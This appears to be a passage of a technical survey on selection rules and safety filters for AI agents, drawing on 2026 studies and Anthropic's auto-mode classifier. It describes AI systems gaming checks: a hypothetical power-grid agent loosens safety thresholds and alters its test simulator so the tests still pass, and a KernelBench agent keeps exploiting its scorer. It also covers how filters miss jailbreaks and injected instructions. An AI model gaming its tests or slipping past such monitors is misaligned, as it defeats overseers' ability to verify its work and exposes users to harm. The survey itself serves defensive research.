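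Best-of-N satisfies the same kind of bound, since it makes no output more than N times as likely as it would be in a single draw. Taylor showed that a quantilizer is optimal among rules that satisfy a given bound of this kind. In the worked example, ordinary candidates from the top thirtieth are worth about 1.6 on average, compared with 1.4 for ordinary winners of best-of-30.

### Why the proposer has to be safe

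The bound multiplies the proposer's risk, so it is useful only when that risk is small. If the proposer writes a harmful patch once in 100,000 drafts, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% will submit one at most once in 1,000 attempts. But if the proposer has learned to exploit the scorer in one draft out of three, the top third may consist entirely of exploits. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% would then submit an exploit every time, compared with 33% of the time for a single draft submitted without selection.

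Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose some damage requires five particular actions in a row, and the proposer takes each with probability 1%, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% at every step can raise each probability to 10%, making the sequence 100,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a terminal agent that makes dozens of choices per task faces a similar problem.

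An agent might also pass its task to a program that does maximize the score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. But writing an optimizer can be ordinary work for a coding agent. AlphaEvolve's proposer routinely writes search programs, and selecting among them with less pressure on the score would not limit the search that each one runs.

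### Penalizing unusual candidates

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce a candidate's score if it looks unlike the proposer's typical output. Their method still takes the highest adjusted score, so by the division used here it changes the scorer rather than the selection rule. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, and the adjusted score is

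reward model's score − λ · (prediction error)².

Training the network requires sample answers from the proposer, but no labels marking them right or wrong. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as running the reward model.

The experiments used best-of-N with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the proposer and OASST as the reward model. The penalty was trained only on GSM8K but also applied to MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows peak accuracy across all N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

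| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline. It also raised the peak, which choosing a better N could not have done. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so the reward model was making selection worse there.

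One reason may be that the penalty favours answers in the requested format. On a problem about laundry, a long answer with a mistake and no properly formatted result ranked first of 1,000 by reward alone and 996th with the penalty. The method's accuracy depends on what the network learns to predict. With randomly generated features as the target, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9% across all penalty strengths, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. More accurate predictors did not help, because they also predicted unusual answers well.

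Like a quantilizer, this method assumes that the proposer's typical output is safe. If a third of the proposer's answers exploit the scorer, a network trained on all its answers will treat exploits as normal. The experiments cover wrong answers to reasoning questions, and Yu, Wu and Block leave safety tasks to future work.

### Limiting capability to avoid catastrophe

The methods above aim to improve average results. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that limiting optimization can be necessary to prevent disaster. They claim that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe.

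One example is a coding agent that maintains software for a power grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing scores on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be safer because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

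One definition of catastrophe is performance below a threshold a, set somewhere between two baselines. One baseline is the value of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as one that makes a robot fall over and lie still. The other is the value of a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal, which is expected to be much worse.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

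information ≥ (1/p) · KL(a ‖ b).

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and b is the mean true value of pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term is the divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities a and b. Roughly, the designer has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach at least one of them.

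With a = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p of one in a billion, the theorem requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a lot of human feedback, but less than the text used to train a large language model. The KL term grows with the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to specify a particular one. If one outcome in a million is safe and they are otherwise alike, finding a safe one takes about 20 bits. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by supposing that specifying one outcome takes terabytes. Their argument therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare or on individual outcomes being extraordinarily hard to reach.

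The theorem also assumes that the objective stays fixed, that the agent knows its environment and fully maximizes the objective, and that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under the last assumption, learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. An extension groups similar outcomes and gives each group a single value, but still assumes that the values of different groups are independent.

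Under a companion result called Goldilocks' Law, limited optimization can beat the uninformed baseline however little information the designer supplies, provided the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The limited agent here applies exponential tilting to those policies, so it is soft selection with a safe proposer. The theorem proves that a suitable objective and level of pressure exist, but it does not give a way to find them or show that a particular scorer would work.

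Present agents only partly meet these conditions. Best-of-N maximizes a fixed score, but only over the candidates in its pool. Evolutionary loops come closer because they optimize against one scorer over many rounds, though the exploits described earlier mostly produced bad programs inside test environments. Developers also revise scorers when they find exploits. Marklund and colleagues reply that there are too many possible failures to rule out one by one. The KernelBench hacker, which kept finding exploits after 14 rounds of patches, gives this some support.

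An LLM proposer also differs greatly from the paper's uninformed policy. It has already learned a great deal about computers and can cause harm without further selection, so limiting the search does not return it to a harmless baseline. As Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, developers usually stop training early and deploy models with fixed weights, and such models do not explicitly maximize an objective during use. It remains open whether they behave as if they did. The paper gives a good reason not to combine a fixed scorer with unlimited search, but it does not establish that current agents are close to the catastrophic regime.

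### What it takes to tune these rules

Every rule here has a strength setting, and the best setting depends on quantities that developers rarely know. For InferenceTimePessimism, the ideal β is the scorer's typical error divided by the square root of the coverage coefficient. Setting a quantilizer's strength requires an estimate of how often its proposer does something harmful. Developers can train the penalty on unusual candidates without correct answers, but they still need some to find the best λ.

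HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. The tuned rule is then only as reliable as that substitute. If an exploit raises both the substitute's score and the everyday reward model's score, calibration would favor selecting harder.

Calibration can easily miss rare errors. If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, a random sample needs about 3,000 candidates to have a 95% chance of containing one. Rating all 3,000 with the ordinary scorer and getting true scores for only the top ten, where the exploits will be, takes less work than getting true scores for the whole sample. Once the exploit is found, correcting the scorer may be better than weakening the selection. In the worked example, the best top-fraction rule reaches about 1.24, while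 the corrected scorer reaches 2.3 with 1,000 candidates.

Developers also have to repeat the calibration when they change the proposer. If further training raised the exploit's frequency to one draft in three, an agent using the setting chosen for the old model would submit exploits most of the time. Recalibrating soft best-of-N would lower λ to 0, but the agent would still submit an exploit a third of the time.

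## Safety filters before, during and after selection

A safety filter can reject every candidate, whereas a gentler selection rule has to return one even if all of them are harmful. Engineers can put a safety check in the proposer, on each candidate before scoring, inside the score, or on the winner. In the coding agent example, the unsafe patches are again those that make every test pass by switching off the password check.

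Safety training and safety instructions make the proposer write fewer unsafe patches. This helps even an agent that makes a single attempt, and it can prevent harms that no filter would recognize. But both act before the agent selects a patch, so if a few unsafe patches remain and score well, selection will favor them.

A filter on each candidate patch removes the unsafe ones it detects, however high they would have scored. Any unsafe patch that the filter rates as safe is still scored and can be selected.

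A safety term in the score subtracts a penalty from a patch's rating. This suits harms that come in degrees, where a filter would need an arbitrary cutoff. But a patch with a high enough rating can be selected despite the penalty.

A check after selection, such as a human review or a trial run in a copy of the real system, can be slow and thorough because it examines only one patch. It can reject that patch but cannot supply a better one, and it cannot prevent damage the agent has already done while working.

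### How selection concentrates a filter's misses

Suppose that 5% of the proposer's patches are unsafe, and that a filter misses 2% of those and never rejects a safe patch. The filter then misses one unsafe patch per 1,000 proposed, so about 0.1% of the patches that pass it are unsafe. Suppose also that unsafe patches always outscore safe ones. The final check misses 10% of unsafe patches, independently of the filter, and the agent submits nothing if the check rejects the winner. The table shows how often the agent submits an unsafe patch.

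| Candidates | No filter | Filter | Filter and final check | Filter, then a random survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 63% | 6.3% | 0.1% |

The filter cuts the risk fiftyfold for a single draft but only about tenfold for the best of 100. The filtered proposer is in effect the one from the earlier worked example, where one candidate in 1,000 fooled the scorer. Choosing at random from the candidates that pass the filter keeps the risk at 0.1% for any number of candidates, but gives up the benefit of reranking.

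Halving either the proposer's unsafe rate or the filter's miss rate lowers the risk at 100 candidates from 9.5% to 4.9%.

Running the same filter again on the winner changes nothing, because the winner has already passed it. A different check helps only to the extent that it catches unsafe patches the filter misses. If half of the unsafe patches that pass the filter also pass the final check, and the check catches 90% of the rest, the risk at 100 candidates is 5.2%, compared with 1.0% if the check caught 90% of all the unsafe patches that pass the filter.

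The concentration also depends on unsafe patches outscoring safe ones. If they scored no better, the filtered risk would stay at 0.1% for any number of candidates. Developers can test this by checking winners instead of random proposals. Among 1,000 winners from filtered pools of 100, they would find about 95 unsafe patches if unsafe patches outscore safe ones, and about one if they don't.

### Redrawing after a rejection

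Suppose the agent ranks 100 unfiltered patches and uses the filter only on the winner. If the filter rejects the winner, the agent could move down the ranking until a patch passes. This gives the same 9.5% risk as filtering every patch first, but takes about six checks instead of 100.

Drawing a new pool after each rejection is far worse. The winner of an unfiltered pool is safe only 0.6% of the time. It is unsafe but passes the filter 2.0% of the time, and the filter rejects it the other 97.4% of the time, so the agent draws again. The agent draws 39 pools on average, and the patch it finally submits is unsafe 77% of the time (2.0 out of 2.6), because nearly every new pool gives another unsafe patch a chance to pass the filter.

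Redrawing single drafts raises the risk only from 0.100% to 0.105% here, because most new drafts are safe. But if the proposer writes only unsafe patches for a task, a filter with an independent 2% chance of missing each one would let at least one through within 20 attempts 33% of the time. Limiting retries therefore improves safety as well as saving computation.

### A robot whose scorer misjudges physics

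*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how selection affects safety when the scorer makes errors. A robot-control model proposes N short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator predicts the next five control steps for each. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score, which weights safety and task progress equally. The tasks include placing an apple on a plate, with rules about how to grip objects and avoid obstacles and simulated human hands.

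The researchers ran 60 cases ten times each, with N from 1 to 75. They added errors to the scorer and left the proposer and the robot's environment unchanged. One faulty scorer misplaced objects by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| | Completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
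|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty scorers (pooled) | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection with the faulty scorers still helped on average. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

Safety got worse on some groups of tasks as N rose. On the hardest tasks involving people, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The pattern held when the researchers increased the runs per task from 10 to 18. In a banana-placing task with the under-responsive arm, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, although the robot completed the task every time.

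Not all of these declines are reward hacking, since in the tasks involving people the predicted score fell along with the results. The decline in a set of obstacle tasks with misplaced objects fits the definition better. Between N = 30 and N = 75, the average predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the score from the accurate simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion fell from 32% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues chose which groups to highlight after seeing the results, so these cases show that more selection can do harm, but not how often it does.

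### Accepted and missed unsafe choices

The robot can select an unsafe action in two ways. In an accepted unsafe choice, the scorer predicts the violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the penalty. This can happen even with a perfect scorer, and a filter that rejects every action with a predicted violation would prevent it. In a missed unsafe choice, the scorer predicts no violation, so a filter based on the same prediction would not reject the action.

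To isolate the misses, Khattar and colleagues used a safety-first rule, which discards every action with a predicted violation and picks the remaining action with the most progress. They applied it to saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the scorer that misplaced objects. The rule selected a missed unsafe action in 95 decisions when choosing from the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when choosing from all 75. They saved about 20,000 decisions across all 60 cases, so these counts are probably around 1% of decisions.

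With 5 candidates, the rule found no apparently safe action in 268 decisions and selected nothing, while with 75 it always selected something. Part of the increase in unsafe actions may therefore come from those 268 decisions, which the count for 5 candidates leaves out. The comparison shows that a larger pool leads to more unsafe actions, but not that the scorer's misses caused all of the increase.

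The other two scorers showed the same trend under the ordinary weighted rule, in separate runs at each N. Missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive scorer and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive scorer. Switching to the safety-first rule would not have changed any of these choices. An action with no predicted violation already has the best possible safety score, so if it wins under the weighted rule, it must also have the best progress score among the actions that pass.

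Khattar and colleagues then tried two remedies with N fixed at 75. One was soft best-of-N, the softmax rule described earlier. At the best reported setting for each error, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the under-responsive arm and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2% and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. The gains were smaller with misplaced objects, where safe completion rose from 44.5% to 45.8% and violations fell from 9.8% to 8.2%. The best setting differed between errors, and the researchers found it by trying several on the same 60 cases.

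Two of these results exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with the perfect scorer. Chance may explain some of the difference. The "perfect" scorer is also accurate only about the next five control steps, so always taking its top choice may not be the best way to finish a longer task.

The other remedy was to refit the weights on safety and progress. With the over-responsive arm on the hardest tasks involving people, the new weights removed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% at N = 30 to 86% at N = 75. On held-out cases, the new weights helped slightly with the over-responsive arm, but with the under-responsive arm they lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%.

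With misplaced objects, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. A procedure that maximizes average reward may give an unreliable safety score no weight, which is a poor outcome if safety is the main concern.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

For text, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank answers by

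r − λc,

where r is a reward model's score for helpfulness, c is a cost model's score for harm, and λ is the price of harm. (This λ is unrelated to the softmax setting used earlier.) Developers often set such a price by hand. This method instead finds the price at which the average cost of the selected answers equals a chosen budget.

The derivation maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the proposer, while keeping the average cost within the budget. The solution is the tilted distribution described earlier, which weights each answer by e^((r − λc)/β). Under this distribution, the average cost changes with λ at the rate −Var(c)/β, where Var(c) is the variance of the cost among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Raising λ therefore never raises the average cost, so a binary search on sample answers finds the right λ.

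A budget for average cost treats many small harms and a few large ones alike. An agent meets a budget of 0.1 whether every answer has a cost of 0.1 or one answer in a hundred has a cost of 10 and the rest have none. The penalty also depends on the cost model, so it doesn't protect against harms that the cost model misses.

Chittepu and colleagues compared this penalty with safety training, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter models. Among the methods that leave the proposer unchanged, best-of-N with the calibrated penalty had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, which trains the proposer under a similar limit on harm, did better. Methods that applied the penalty at every token (a word or part of a word) reduced harm, but they made the Llama proposer's responses less helpful.

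The penalty greatly reduced harm as measured by specialized reward and cost models, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with λ. The paper points out that GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishes helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two have a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. That is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the scoring models and the specialized graders may also share errors, which would exaggerate the improvement.

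*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports over 90% safe responses from best-of-10 with a safety penalty, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The proposer had also received different safety training, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain.

### Filtering while the text is being written

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters an answer one token at a time. A small network estimates V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. At each step, the method draws several possible next tokens and accepts the first one whose V is at least a threshold c. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the highest V.

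Accepting the first token that passes puts much less pressure on the safety estimate than taking the token with the highest estimate. In the patch example, an agent that submitted the first patch to pass the filter would have a risk of about 0.1%, however many patches it was allowed to draw. The fallback restores some of that pressure, because it selects the token with the highest estimate exactly when all the options look bad.

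The method also limits how often the filter disturbs an answer that would have been safe anyway. If V is exact and the proposer answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of safe answers it disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p.

If V, the probability that an answer will end safely, starts at p = 0.9, then at most 11% of the answers that do end safely will ever reach a threshold of 0.5, and at most 2.8% will reach a threshold of 0.2. This is because, among those answers, the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, stay constant on average from one token to the next, and the chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The odds start at 1/9 and must rise ninefold for V to fall to 0.5, so the chance is at most 1/9, or 11%. Real estimates of V are inexact, so the researchers set the threshold using a separate sample of safe answers.

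A further test compared the threshold with a method that weights tokens exponentially by V, with varying amounts of random noise added to V. The threshold produced harmless answers more often in 14 of 15 comparisons, though several of the differences were within sampling error. The gap was widest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the unfiltered model was harmless 76% of the time. The threshold raised this to 93.5% without added noise and 87.5% with the most noise, while exponential weighting gave 79.5% in both cases.

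Random noise is a mild test, because the errors that selection exploits tend to be systematic. The same language model also labelled the filter's training data and graded the final answers. If that model misclassified a harmful answer as safe, the answer would have counted as safe in both the training data and the final grading.

### Comparing positions in real agents

None of these studies tests the same filter in all four positions with the proposer and selection rule held fixed. Several compare two positions, but most of these use agents that consider one plan or action at a time, so they do not measure how selection favors unsafe candidates that the filter missed.

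*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making an agent safer. Safety instructions have the model list the task's safety constraints before it starts, while a safety-aware evolutionary search combines and rewrites candidate actions that score well for safety. On simulated tool-use tasks, GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 31.7% of cases with neither method, 7.1% with the instructions alone and 6.3% with the search alone. Whether using both helps further is unclear, because the paper gives two different rates for the combination, 7.0% and 2.1%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

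*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same filters on the user's instruction and on the agent's plan. The agent was a simulated household robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and five kinds of attack disguised the harmful requests. Without a filter, 47.7% of the requests led to the harmful outcome. The table gives results for two filters that read only text.

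| Filter and position | Missed, average | Missed, range across attacks | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, instruction | 40.0% | 15–67% | 20.1% |
| Llama Guard, plan | 44.4% | 41–48% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 33.1% | 8–65% | 19.7% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.0% | 35–43% | 19.6% |

On average, the filter's position made almost no difference to the harm. Misses varied much less for the plan filters, probably because the attacks change the wording of the request more than the steps needed to carry it out. However, Llama Guard wrongly blocked 21.7% of safe tasks when it checked the plan, compared with 2.7% when it checked the instruction. The study did not combine the two positions, which would have shown how far their misses overlap.

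The paper also tests two filters that check each physical action just before the robot performs it. RoboSafe missed only 7.2% of attacks, which the paper attributes to the filter's late position. But AgentSpec, in the same position, missed 80.5%, so position cannot be the main reason. RoboSafe also blocked 91% of safe tasks, so its low miss rate is mostly the result of blocking nearly everything.

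Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their company's product in *RAIL Guard*, comparing a filter on an agent's text with a filter on its proposed tool calls. Without a filter, 10.6% of runs across four models included an unsafe tool call, compared with 8.1% with the text filter and 7.7% with the tool-call filter. The difference between the two filters was not statistically significant. Letting the agent revise a blocked plan lowered the rate to 7.1%.

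The better filter position depended on the proposer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the unsafe rate was 2.4% with the text filter and 6.8% with the action filter, apparently because this model rarely makes a dangerous call after refusing in words. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the action filter did better. Changing the proposer could also matter more than adding a filter. GPT-5.3 made unsafe calls in 14.0% of runs with the action filter and plan revision, while GPT-5.2 did so in 8.0% with no filter at all.

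*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using predictions of an action's consequences. In one, the agent could consult the prediction as advice. In the other, the prediction controlled a gate, and the agent had to revise any blocked action and submit it for another check. On digital office tasks, the gate improved safety scores for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, while advice changed them by −3.4 to +2.6 points.

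The gate was less useful on household tasks, where the rate of confirmed safe success rose for one model and fell for three. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens as an unguarded agent on the office tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks. Some of the safety gains persisted with corrupted predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

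A filter can also miss a danger because it runs at the wrong stage. In *S³*, Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026) tested checks on the user's input, memory, plans, tool choices, tool execution and tool results, and found that single mechanisms left agents vulnerable to risks arising at other stages. For example, a check on the user's request cannot detect a malicious instruction on a web page that the agent opens later. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a check placed on the agent's final reply because checking every call would slow the agent down. This check can withhold the reply, but it runs too late to prevent earlier actions, such as deleting a file.

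### A filter on every action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. A fast classifier, prompted to err toward blocking, checks each one first. If it flags an action, a slower classifier reasons about that action and can overrule the flag.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed, 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
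|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both classifiers | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower classifier receives only flagged actions, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the fast one missed. The final check in the patch example examines only what has passed, so it reduces misses but can add false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal for an agent that takes many steps, because even a rate of 0.4% per action gives a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block over 100 ordinary actions.

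The filter reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

After a block, the agent can look for a safer approach, but three blocks in a row or 20 in a session end automatic approval. In the worst case, if an agent kept proposing dangerous actions and the filter had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one getting through in three attempts would be 43%. An agent that switches to a safe alternative after a block poses much less risk.

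Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes improvements to the filter. When Apollo Research attacked the filter with synthetic dangerous actions, it missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, none of 720 attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the proposer provided nearly all of the protection in that test.

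Anthropic also compared the filter with human reviewers. A research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests shown to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers had rejected only six of those, or 5%. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have rejected about 16. In the patch example, a final check that caught only 5% of what the filter missed would lower the risk at 100 candidates from 9.5% to 9.0%. A reviewer who carefully examined one finished patch, instead of approving dozens of commands during a session, would probably catch more.
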